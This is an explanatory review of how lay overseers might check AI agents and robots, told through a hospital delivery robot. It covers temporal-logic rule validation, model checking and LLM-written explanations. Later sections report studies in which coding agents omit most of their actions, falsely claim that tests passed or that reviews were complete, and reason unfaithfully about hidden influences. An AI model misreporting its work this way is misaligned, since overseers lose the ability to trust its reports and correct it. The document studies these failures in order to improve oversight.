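| Amitai and colleagues, second study | 13 graduate students | Find what triggers a fault | Yes |
| Amitai and colleagues, first study | 38 laypeople | Match queries with clips and descriptions | No |
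| Lage and colleagues | 147 people online | Predict actions | No |
| Admoni and colleagues | 192 people online | Match summaries with agents | No |
| Boggess and colleagues | 20 and 21 people | Answer questions and predict behaviour | No |

The three studies of faulty agents used different games, faults and questions, so their results can't establish which method works best. Rachum and colleagues note that no such study has compared methods directly on a controlled set of faults.

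Participants in the three studies were not asked to approve or reject a single agent that might have been safe. The studies therefore provide neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate for the decision a hospital would face. Participants also didn't need to recognise a hazard from their own knowledge of a place, as a nurse would have to with the fire door.

### How much can clean runs prove?

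Suppose a hospital picks trips at random, and the robot keeps the fire door clear on all of them. The robot may still block the door on other trips. If it does so on a share p of all trips, the chance that n random trips are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Random trips, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
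|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Five clean trips are very weak evidence that a robot is safe. A robot that blocked the door on 45% of its trips would still have a one-in-twenty chance of making five trips without blocking it. For larger samples, the failure rate that would go unseen with the same one-in-twenty chance is roughly 3 divided by the number of trips, and it never reaches zero.

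The same calculation applies to general statements in a text summary. According to one summary in the study by Admoni and colleagues, an agent consistently avoided lava. If the 50 runs behind such a statement were chosen at random and the agent avoided lava in all of them, it could still step into lava in up to 6% of runs.

The bounds don't apply to clips that a program has selected. A random sample gives every trip the same chance of being included, whatever happens on it, but HIGHLIGHTS almost never includes a moment with a low score. The hospital robot could block the fire door on every trip and still produce 40 clean clips, as long as none of the chosen moments was near the lift. A nurse who watched them would have no basis for any upper bound below 100% on the share of trips where the robot blocks the door.

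ASQ-IT is a partial exception, because it chooses at random among the clips that match a query. A nurse could ask for trips through the service passage and look for blocked doors. But the program shows at most four clips at a time. If none of the four showed a blocked door, the upper bound on the share of trips with one would still be 53%, and that bound would apply only to recorded trips through the passage.

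The calculation also assumes that the viewer notices every failure. If nurses noticed only half of the blocked doors, the upper bound after 300 trips in which they saw none would be about 2% instead of 1%. Watching 300 seven-minute trips would take 35 hours, so nurses would probably miss some blocked doors. Once somebody has identified blocked doors as a danger, a program could search the recordings for them and leave the nurses to check the doubtful cases.

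Finally, clean trips on ordinary weekdays are no evidence of where the robot would stop during an evacuation, so the hospital would have to run fire drills with it and count those trips separately.

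## Can non-experts check safety from written rules?

Unlike a sample of recorded trips, a written rule covers every trip, including those during an evacuation. Reading it also takes much less time than watching 300 recordings. If the hospital robot's software enforced the rule, staff could check the rule instead of the recordings.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Engineers often write such rules in temporal logic, the notation behind ASQ-IT's menus, where G means "always" and F means "eventually". A version called signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and measured quantities such as distance. Here is a rule for the hospital robot, with time in minutes:

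```
in symbols:  F[0,10] (at Ward B)
in English:  At some moment in the first 10 minutes,
             the robot is at Ward B.
```

A rule against blocking fire doors would use G instead: G[0,10] not (blocking fire door). This requires the door to stay clear for the full 10 minutes.

Temporal logic also defines safety properties exactly. *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning* (Yang, Ward and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition, in which a rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a point after which no continuation could repair the violation. "Never block a fire door" is a safety property because once the robot has blocked one, nothing it does later can undo that. "Eventually reach Ward B" is not a safety property without a time limit, because a robot that is still on its way after an hour may still arrive. Adding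 the 10-minute limit makes it one, because a robot that hasn't arrived after 10 minutes can no longer meet the deadline.

### One good plan proves nothing

A rule is valid if every plan it permits is acceptable. In symbols, if L(φ) is the set of plans that satisfy the rule φ, and A is the set of acceptable plans, then φ is valid when L(φ) ⊆ A. The rule about reaching Ward B within 10 minutes fails this test:

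| Plan | Does the rule permit it? | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the alcove, arrive after 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Wait in front of the fire door, arrive after 7 minutes | Yes | No |
| Arrive after 7 minutes without the medicine | Yes | No |

Either the second or the third plan is enough to show that the rule is invalid. A nurse who thinks of the first plan may still be tempted to approve the rule, although that plan shows only that the rule permits something good.

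Adding the rule about fire doors would exclude the second plan but not the third, so the nurse would have to ask again which plans the two rules together permit. There might be none, if every route that keeps the door clear takes too long.

### The capture-the-flag study

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people validate rules of this kind. Of the 62 participants, 13 were familiar with formal methods, which use logic to specify and check systems. Everyone learned the notation and got feedback on practice questions.

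Each person then judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map for a game of capture the flag and a rule that limited what the blue team could do. Blue had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red players, who never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- The rule is valid, because blue wins with every plan it permits.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
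- The rule is invalid, because blue can obey it and still lose.

On average, people answered 45% of the cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Choosing among the three answers at random would give 33%. But half of the 60 rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Some participants saw a given rule as a formula, some as indented English text and some as a decision tree. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. People tended to prefer the English. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not clearly harder, but none of the rules was very long.

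People leaned towards answering "valid". They gave many more right answers than wrong ones when the rule was valid, but many more wrong answers than right ones when blue could obey the rule and lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Some of the wrong answers may have rejected the rule for the wrong reason, so people may have caught more bad rules than these results imply.

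Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher. They were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong, so a hospital couldn't take an expert's confidence as a sign that a rule is safe. Siu and colleagues point out that such experts seldom validate rules by hand, and that auditors, who look for ways to break rules, may have more useful training.

The game was new to everyone, and participants who answered wrongly only missed a bonus. Nurses who know their ward and worry about fires might do better. Still, the rules were much simpler than those a real robot would need.

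Many researchers had assumed that people could check safety from written rules. Siu and colleagues searched papers from 2012 to 2022 and found 25 that described temporal logic as interpretable, explainable or transparent to people. Three cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its authors.

### Does working through examples help?

*STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up study by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), used active learning, in which students work on a problem themselves instead of only reading about it. The 55 participants each judged ten rules for a simpler game, in which blue had to reach a goal within 30 steps without going near the red players. They answered "valid" or "invalid" for each rule, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

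One group answered directly. The other two first had to draw routes that obeyed the rule, either three winning routes to answer "valid" or one losing route to answer "invalid". For one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the rule.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew routes with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

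Accuracy did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. These figures leave out eight people who gave up. With about 15 people left in each group, the study could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Even so, Hurley and colleagues consider 60% to 70% accuracy unacceptable for most real uses.

The routes help explain why the exercise achieved so little. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that obeyed the rule. Some people evidently understood the rule well enough to draw winning routes, but then took those routes as proof that blue would always win.

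Participants in this study did not show the earlier tendency to answer "valid". One possible reason is that two of the groups needed three routes to answer "valid" but only one to answer "invalid".

One participant used the promising strategy of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, then checking whether the rule would prevent it. A nurse could similarly ask how the robot could obey a rule and still cause harm. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find them. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates example behaviours for a formula. The researchers used it to write rules for driving scenarios and found it useful even though they had a background in logic.

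### What a model checker proves

Software is much better than people at considering every possibility. A model checker is a program that examines every situation a system can reach in a model, and either proves that the system never breaks a given rule or returns a counterexample, which is a run that breaks it. Yang and colleagues use one to check robot programs written by a language model:

1. The language model writes a program for the task.
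2. An algorithm converts the program into a diagram of its possible states and the steps between them.
3. The algorithm combines this diagram with every combination of sensor readings the robot could receive.
4. The model checker searches the result for a run that breaks a safety rule.

If an engineer had added fire doors to the hospital robot's model, the checker might return this counterexample:

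```
load medicine → enter passage → lift is full
→ wait in front of fire door   (breaks the rule)
```

A nurse can easily follow a counterexample because it describes a single trip, but the nurse or an engineer still has to decide whether that trip could really happen. In the model that Yang and colleagues use, any combination of sensor readings can follow any other, so a counterexample might depend on a bed that appears in the passage and vanishes a second later. This is a reasonable choice for safety because the checker covers too many situations rather than too few.

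| Result | What it establishes | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No violation | No run in the model breaks the rule | Is the rule right, and does the model match the hospital? |
| Counterexample | At least one run in the model breaks the rule | Could this run happen, and would it do harm? |
| Out of time or memory | Nothing about the runs it didn't examine | Everything above |

The last result is common for long plans. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) review 38 studies of language-model agents and find that existing systems can verify plans of about 5 to 30 actions, while some software tasks take hundreds. Verifying short plans separately can reduce the work. Yang and colleagues prove that a chain of safe plans is also safe, as long as no switch between plans breaks a rule. For example, if the robot keeps the fire door clear on the trip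 to Ward B and on the trip back, someone would still have to check that it doesn't block the door while it waits between trips.

A "no violation" result, like a plan validator's verdict, is only as reliable as the rule and the model behind it. If the hospital checks only that the robot reaches Ward B within 10 minutes, a robot that arrives on time will pass even if it blocks the fire door.

The robot can also carry out a safe plan unsafely. For this reason, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates formal guarantees from statistical and other test evidence. Even with a proof that the plan has the robot wait beside the fire door, its wheels might not stop in the right place, so the hospital would also need test drives.

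### When a language model writes the rule

Few nurses could write a logic formula, but a language model can translate their words into one. Newcomb and Ochoa tested six language models on 15 requirements from real software documents in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026). Each model translated each requirement five times, and the researchers judged all 450 formulas by hand. The models got between 63% and 83% right on the first try. These models date from 2025, so current ones probably make fewer mistakes.

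Some wrong formulas look convincing. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two conditions, and only 17% of its translations were correct. The models often got the "if-then" the wrong way round. The same mistake could happen with the instruction "The robot may wait by the lift, except during a fire alarm":

```
wrong:  G (no alarm → may wait by lift)
right:  G (alarm → may not wait by lift)
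```

The wrong formula does not restrict the robot during an alarm. In logic, an "if-then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false, so a robot that waits by the lift throughout the alarm satisfies the formula. Translating the formula back into English might not help people notice the error, because most would probably take "When there is no alarm, the robot may wait by the lift" to mean that it may not wait there during an alarm.

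The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. Under one requirement, only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen, but many formulas covered just one of these halves. A nurse who checks each part of a formula against the original sentence might catch such an omission. Each formula came with a short explanation for developers without training in logic, but Newcomb and Ochoa did not test whether the explanations helped anyone find mistakes.

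Asking for several translations makes it more likely that one is correct. With five tries, every model produced at least one correct formula for 87% or more of the requirements, but someone then has to identify it. Agreement between the tries is not a reliable guide, because the model with the highest first-try accuracy was also the least consistent. It often wrote the same rule correctly in different ways.

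A computer can easily check that a formula is well-formed, but this check catches few of these errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL. Of its translations, 96.1% were well-formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. If a model checker works from a wrong translation, its verdict gives false assurance.

### Asking the user what the rule should mean

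Some errors come from unclear instructions. "Avoid the lift and the passage during visiting hours" could mean avoiding the lift all day or only during visiting hours. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, describe a program that keeps several possible readings of such a sentence and scores how plausible each one is. *ClarifySTL* (2026) prompts the user to clarify vague wording before it writes a formula. If a nurse asked for the robot to arrive "soon", it could prompt the nurse for a number of minutes.

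*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) translates the user's conditions into formulas and then back into English, so that the user can check the translation and tick the versions that are right. A language model writes a plan, a model checker lists the rules the plan breaks, and the language model can revise the plan up to twice. In one test task, a counsellor must take three relatives from a hospital waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time, without leaving certain pairs alone together.

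Twelve people tried the program. They rated its plans better than those of a language model alone, and the program more useful and satisfying. All of them said checking the rules gave them a sense of control. But Lee and colleagues measured only opinions, and did not plant any wrong formulas to see whether people would notice.

Such errors are easy to miss. In one example rule from the *VeriPlan* paper, a robot keeps cleaning until it has finished or its battery is dead. The formula printed beside the rule has an extra "not", so the robot has to clean only until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead. A fully charged robot that never starts cleaning would satisfy this formula, but a user who saw only the English sentence would have no reason to object.

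The program also has sliders for how strictly to enforce each rule. If a slider is below 100%, the program may leave that rule out of a check. One participant chose 70% for the rule that no relative may walk without the counsellor, although the task described this rule as part of the hospital's safety protocol. Sliders suit preferences about meeting times, but a hospital would be wise to lock them for safety rules.

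### Judging runs instead of formulas

People may find it easier to judge a single run than a rule. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study by Greenman and colleagues in which students and researchers trained in temporal logic decided whether particular runs satisfied a formula. These participants did better than those in the capture-the-flag study, although their training and having only two answers to choose from probably helped. Both groups had more trouble when the right answer was no.

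*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) goes further by not requiring the user to work with formulas at all. Its program starts with a large set of candidate formulas and looks for a run that satisfies one formula but violates another. The user says whether the run is acceptable, and the program discards every formula that conflicts with the answer.

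In their main example, a robot has to deliver each object before it picks up the next. At one point, the program's best guess was a weaker rule, which required only that some delivery follow every pickup. It then showed the user a run with two pickups in a row followed by one delivery. The user rejected the run, which eliminated the weaker rule. The program found the right rule after 16 judged runs, helped by a hint in plain words that an object should be delivered after a pickup. Without the hint, it would have needed 20.

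Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 rules, with up to 5.1 million candidate formulas. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found every rule and needed an average of about six judgements beyond an initial ten. A simulated user gave all the answers and never misjudged a run. One mistaken answer from a real user, such as a tired nurse, could make the program discard the right rule.

In the hospital example, the program might show a nurse two trips that differ only in whether the robot waits in front of the fire door. The nurse would probably see at once which to reject, and would not have to think of the door unprompted. But as with ASQ-IT's menus, someone would first have to add "blocking fire door" to the program's list of facts.

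### Replaying a plan in a copy of the room

Simulating a plan before the robot carries it out can also make the plan easier to judge. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) describes a program that builds a simulated copy of a real place from a robot's own scan. The program finds or generates a 3D model of each object, uses a language model to work out what the robot can do with the object, and runs the plan in the copy.

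In one study, 93 people predicted whether plans would succeed. They saw a picture of the scene, along with either a simulated replay of the plan or a video of the robot's original scan, which looks like a cloud of coloured dots.

Some of the plans failed because a step was impossible, such as a one-armed robot trying to open a fridge while holding a mug. For these plans, the replay raised accuracy by up to 18%, a statistically significant improvement. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people forget the robot's limits because they themselves could easily open a fridge with a mug in one hand. The replay could also display an error message when a step failed, so some participants may have learned more from the message than from the pictures.

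In other plans, every step worked but the result could still be wrong, such as a tower with its blocks in the wrong order. The replay brought no statistically significant improvement for these plans. Blocking a fire door is closer to this kind of failure, because every step of the robot's trip works and no error message would appear. A nurse might still recognise the door in the replay if the robot had scanned it and the program had drawn it correctly.

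The program also has a language model judge each plan from the changes it makes to the simulated room. In one test, the model flagged a plan because the robot had used a knife about 75 centimetres from a person. By default, the model compares the room only before and after the whole plan, so it could miss a fire door that the robot temporarily blocks. Running the model after every step could catch this, but Gauthier and colleagues note that doing so is costly.

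## Can an explanation written by a language model be relied on?

A language model can put a planner's results into ordinary words, or it can be the agent itself and describe its own plan and actions. In the first case, an engineer can compare the explanation with the planner's output, which comes from a search that anyone can repeat. In the second case, there is no such calculation behind the explanation, so the engineer must check it against a record of what the agent did.

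### Translating for a planner

When a nurse types a question to the hospital robot, the question has to be translated into the planner's notation and the answer has to be translated back. Suppose the robot can wait by the lift or in an alcove, and the trip would take 11 minutes if it waited in the alcove. The nurse asks, "Can the robot come without waiting by the lift?"

| Step | If it goes right | If it goes wrong |
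|---|---|---|
| Translate the question | The planner looks for a trip that doesn't wait by the lift | The planner looks for a trip that doesn't use the lift |
| Calculate the answer | It finds the trip with a wait in the alcove | The alcove is missing from the planning model, so it finds nothing |
| Translate the answer | "Yes, but it would be a minute late" | "No, because of the 10-minute limit" |

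Any of these mistakes could leave the nurse believing the robot has to wait by the lift. The nurse couldn't tell from the wording that a step had failed, or which one.

In the chat system described in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, one copy of a language model works out what kind of question the user has asked and which wishes it concerns. Conventional algorithms then calculate which wishes conflict, and another copy of the model words the answer. A third copy suggests questions, because lay users in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any. Before answering such a question, the system shows how it has interpreted it, so a nurse who saw "Can the robot avoid using the lift?" could correct the interpretation if it was wrong.

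In a test of the system, 131 people recruited online had to plan a family's afternoon. The 19 activities were each worth points and had 224 minimal conflicts between them. One group picked questions from a fixed list and got answers from templates, while the other could ask the language model questions in their own words.

| | Templates (65 people) | Language model (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average best score, out of 27 | 20.5 | 20.8 |
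| People who found the best plan | 9 | 10 |
| Average number of questions | 22.8 | 11.4 |

The scores did not differ significantly, but people who used the language model rated the explanations as more helpful. They asked fewer questions, partly because a single question to the model, such as whether any other activity would fit, could cover many activities. In this group, people who asked more questions also scored higher, but that may only be because keen participants tended to do both.

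The researchers checked 100 of the questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. Some of the errors were harmless requests for clarification. In others, the system answered without running the calculation that the question needed, so the user got a fluent reply that wasn't based on a new result. If errors were independent, someone who asked 11 questions would have about a two-in-three chance of having at least one misinterpreted. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, so a newer system would probably make fewer mistakes.

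The study did not measure whether the final wording matched the calculated conflicts, so nobody knows how often participants read a false answer. An engineer can check a template once, before anyone uses it, but a language model writes new text every time. A hospital could reasonably use a language model to interpret the nurse's question and a template to write any answer that concerns safety.

### Adapting the explanation to the reader

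*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) describes COMPASS, a program that adapts explanations of plans to AI experts, specialists in fields such as finance, or non-experts. It chooses how detailed and formal the text should be, and whether to use paragraphs or a list. It bases these choices on which explanations similar users accepted before and on an estimate of the user's attention and understanding. A language model then writes the explanation to match these choices. The researchers assumed that another program would supply the estimate and did not build one.

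In one survey, five computer scientists read 72 explanations of plans for a building site and a farm, and judged which of three kinds of reader each was for. They recognised the versions for non-experts 36.7% of the time for the building site and 23.3% for the farm, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. They recognised 90% of the farm explanations for AI experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that the planner's technical terms, such as "Pareto optimality", made the texts seem meant for experts. A casual tone does little to help a reader who doesn't know these terms. The judges were not laypeople, so the survey doesn't show directly how well a non-expert would understand the texts.

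In another survey, 32 people, including 13 non-experts, rated an explanation and then a version adapted to their stated preferences. For the building site, six non-experts rated the adapted version higher for its level of detail and six rated it lower. Neither survey tested whether the explanations were accurate.

COMPASS also aims for the style that users are most likely to accept, which could conflict with safety. Nurses might reject a long explanation that lists every stop. After enough rejections, COMPASS would switch to a short summary, and the language model might then leave out the stop in front of the fire door.

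### How much of the work appears in a self-report?

When an agent reports on its own work, there is usually a log to check the report against, but no planner's output. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agents made 355,942 tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command. The paper compared each agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls and its final message to the developer.

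A small example makes the measures easier to follow. A coding agent has to change the hospital robot's software so that the robot waits in the alcove. It plans to read the map file, change the waiting place and run the tests. But it reads files seven times, makes three changes in between and never runs the tests. Its report contains two claims, "Moved the waiting place to the alcove" and "Ran the tests".

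| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Share of logged actions that no claim refers to | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| Recoverability | How well a model that sees only the report can list the types of action in the log | 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Divergence | Share of planned steps that the log doesn't contain in the planned order | 1 of 3, or 33% |
| Repair | Share of the report that fits the plan, minus the share that fits the log | 100% − 50% = 50 points |

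For recoverability, a model that read only the report would list one change and one test run. Half of that list is right, and it covers a tenth of the log. The score, called F1, combines the two shares:

```
F1 = 2 × (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.17
```

In the real sessions, reports referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. The average recoverability was 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of the log. The model only had to name types of action, so a reader who wanted to know which files the agent had changed would probably learn less.

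Most of this omission is unavoidable. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action, a report of that length would omit at least 93% of the session's actions even if every claim were true. Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

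Repair was positive in 39% of the sessions that had all three records. It was correlated with divergence (0.55), so the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because if the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan also fits the log, and repair can't be above zero. The correlation therefore probably overstates how far agents' reports shift towards their plans.

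All these figures concern coding, and 83% of the sessions used a single tool, Claude Code. A delivery robot takes fewer steps per task, so its reports could cover a larger share of them.

### Omissions and false claims

An explanation can leave things out without saying anything false. In the example, leaving out the seven file reads does no harm, whereas "Ran the tests" is false. But an omission can matter for safety. "Delivered the medicine to Ward B in 7 minutes" may be completely true and leave out the two minutes spent in front of the fire door.

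Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure false claims, using a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim that simple rules could not settle. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. The model had accepted 67% of the claims, while the human check accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall result that 35% of claims lacked support. The hand check did find clear examples of false claims, including a report that contained "All tests pass" although the agent had only searched the text of the test files.

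Human annotation gives a better estimate. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from the same collection of sessions with their logs. One researcher made each comparison and another checked it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Some of these claims may have been true, because the researchers also counted claims that went beyond what the log established.

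Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested the problem under controlled conditions. They asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, all small enough for the models to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough for a file to count as read. The final replies in these incomplete runs fell into three groups:

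- 53% contained a false claim that the review was complete.
- 28% did not mention the gap.
- 20% disclosed it.

The most thorough model, Claude Fable 5, read every file in 47 of its 100 runs and falsely claimed a complete review in 39. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of computer work. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) found that 64 of 71 failed tasks ended with a claim of success. Reports of failure seem to be more dependable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of agents that build other agents, the records contradicted nine reports, all of them claims of completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a nurse has more reason to check "Medicine delivered" than "I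 could not deliver the medicine".

### Does the written reasoning determine the action?

Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act. The nurse might hope that this reasoning will explain why the robot chose to wait by the lift. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which written reasoning is faithful only if it identifies every factor that was causally important and correctly describes how these factors led to the decision.

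Researchers can test this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose written plan is to stay in its lane. If someone replaces this with "turn right", a faithful system has to turn right. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a similar test, in which researchers replaced the reasoning of small language models that had to deal with locked and unlocked files. The models' next actions appeared to follow the supplied reasoning.

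Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found that poker-playing agents also did what they had written, but that their decisions often didn't follow from their own rules. Claude Haiku 4.5's actions contradicted its stated decisions only 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner's did so 1.4% of the time. But in one hand, Haiku restated a rule to raise if its estimated chance of winning was above about 22%, put the chance at 42%, and then did not raise. Such lapses accounted for a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, and 8% of DeepSeek's. Nearly all of Haiku's lapses were on the cautious side. A reader can catch this kind of error without knowing how the model works, because the rule and the decision are both in the text.

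Wang's study also shows how easily a poor measurement can make agents look unfaithful. A cruder method, which guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, found contradictions in 26% of Haiku's decisions. It often took an option that the model had mentioned and rejected as the decision.

Reasoning can drive an action and still leave out an important influence on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, looked for such gaps in 15 models. They planted a preference, such as the user's political views, and asked a question on which it could affect the answer. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. The researchers then measured how often an answer followed the preference without any record in the reasoning of a decision to do so:

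```
unrecorded share = share of answers that follow the preference
                   × (1 − share of those with a recorded decision)
```

If 50 of 100 answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records the decision in 30 of those 50, the other 20 are unrecorded. The unrecorded share is therefore 20% of all answers.

In all 15 models, the unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a series of emails, than when they had a plain summary. This makes it harder to check an agent by reading its reasoning, because agents get much of their information from tools. If the hospital robot read a ward manager's complaint about late deliveries, it might choose the faster waiting place without mentioning the complaint.

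Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably solve the problem. It narrowed the difference between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. Gema and colleagues also used another language model to detect when a preference had influenced an answer. Access to the reasoning improved detection only slightly when the preference was in the user's message, and made no clear difference when it came from a tool.

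The experiment used opinion questions rather than plans, and did not test whether the reasoning caused the answers. However, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), a study of the internal workings of five models, supports the same conclusion. It found that concepts with a causal effect on an answer did not always appear in the written reasoning.

Some researchers doubt that current tests can show whether a language model's explanation is reliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that many of these tests change a model's input and look for a change in its output, even though the output can vary when the input stays the same. A single run is therefore weak evidence. Gema and colleagues partly meet this objection because they ran each case three times and compared it with a version that had no planted preference.

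Even perfectly faithful reasoning would leave out the fire door if the door played no part in the robot's choice.

### Linking claims to the log

Defenders of self-reports can reply that software could link each claim to the log, so that readers don't have to trust the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention several recent systems that do this. LEDGER draws a graph that connects claims to their evidence, and TRACER stores the tool result behind each claim as the agent writes the claim. In the hospital, "Arrived at Ward B at 10:42" could link to the robot's recorded position at that time.

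Claims about results are harder to link to evidence in the log than claims about actions. In one session that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent reported that it had fixed a database with missing tables. It had changed the code, and a link could have shown that change. But the new code discarded every command it was supposed to run, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server. A claim like this needs a link to a test of the result. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking every claim about a result if the log contains no test of it.

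Testing the result can also prevent the failure. *Experience Rot* (2026) describes agents whose experience with a tool is out of date. In one set of runs, 281 agents first used the tool in the old way. Of the 97 that then read back what they had written, 94 completed the task. Of the 184 that did not read it back, 183 failed.

Software can also do some of the comparing. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and a list of common reporting errors, and tested it on 419 reports with their logs. Its F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful reports averaged 93%. The same model scored about 13 percentage points lower when the researchers simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. The detector's result is much more encouraging than the larger study's, where the judge that failed was an older and smaller model. But we can't tell from the score alone what share of unfaithful reports the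 detector caught, or what share of faithful ones it wrongly flagged.

Links help only with claims that are in the report. A nurse who followed every link in a report that covered one action in eleven would still not see the other ten. If ordinary software produced the list of stops and photographs straight from the log, the language model could not leave out the stop by the fire door.

The log also has gaps. If the robot can't detect fire doors, a claim such as "No exits blocked" would have no log entry to link to. The nurse could at least see from the missing link that nobody had checked.

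## Do people notice unsafe steps when an agent shows its plan?

A complete log helps only if someone reads it and recognises what is wrong. Many language-model agents show users a plan before they start, a trace of their steps, or both. If such an agent controlled the hospital robot, its plan might be "Load the medicine, take the service passage, wait for the lift, hand over the medicine at Ward B." Researchers have tested whether people catch mistakes in such plans and traces, mostly with office, web and programming tasks, where the danger is a wrong result rather than an injury.

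### Plausible plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied the people closest to laypeople, 248 crowd workers from Prolific, a website for paid research. Most had some experience with language models. In a simulation, an agent carried out six tasks. Its plans were flawed for exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair, and correct for changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. About half of the participants could edit the plans. Within each half, some people approved or corrected every action, while the others let the agent carry out the plan alone. Everyone stated whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome.

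People trusted nearly all the plans. The clearest figures come from the 127 people who could not edit the plans, because they all judged the same ones. On average, 13% of them distrusted the flawed plans and 13% distrusted the correct ones, so their judgements did not distinguish good plans from bad.

This slightly overstates the problem. The flawed plan for the credit card bill still led to the right result about three-quarters of the time, so trusting it was not unreasonable. The currency plan is a fairer test because it never worked without editing. It put two transactions into one step, but the software could carry out only one action per step. At most 20% of the people who saw the unedited plan distrusted it. The training had covered this technical rule, but nobody could have spotted the flaw from everyday knowledge of money.

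Editing raised the success rate for the currency plan from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of all three correct plans. In the alarm task, success fell from about 92% to 79%. Approving individual actions worked better for the trip to Japan, where the plan was correct but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. People who approved each action got the right result 22% or 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who did not. More than three-quarters of these trips still went wrong, even though people could have corrected every action.

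The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models, so the finding that it failed in a third of the cases where it had a good plan is of little use today. People's reactions to a tidy, numbered plan have probably changed much less. One participant mostly kept the default plans because "they looked fine", and a better model would write plans that look at least as good.

### Finding errors after the agent has finished

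*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants all had some experience with agents, so they were not laypeople. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its actions as text and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In another task, the participant believed a log entry saying that the agent had added three items to a pizza order, although the browser showed only two.

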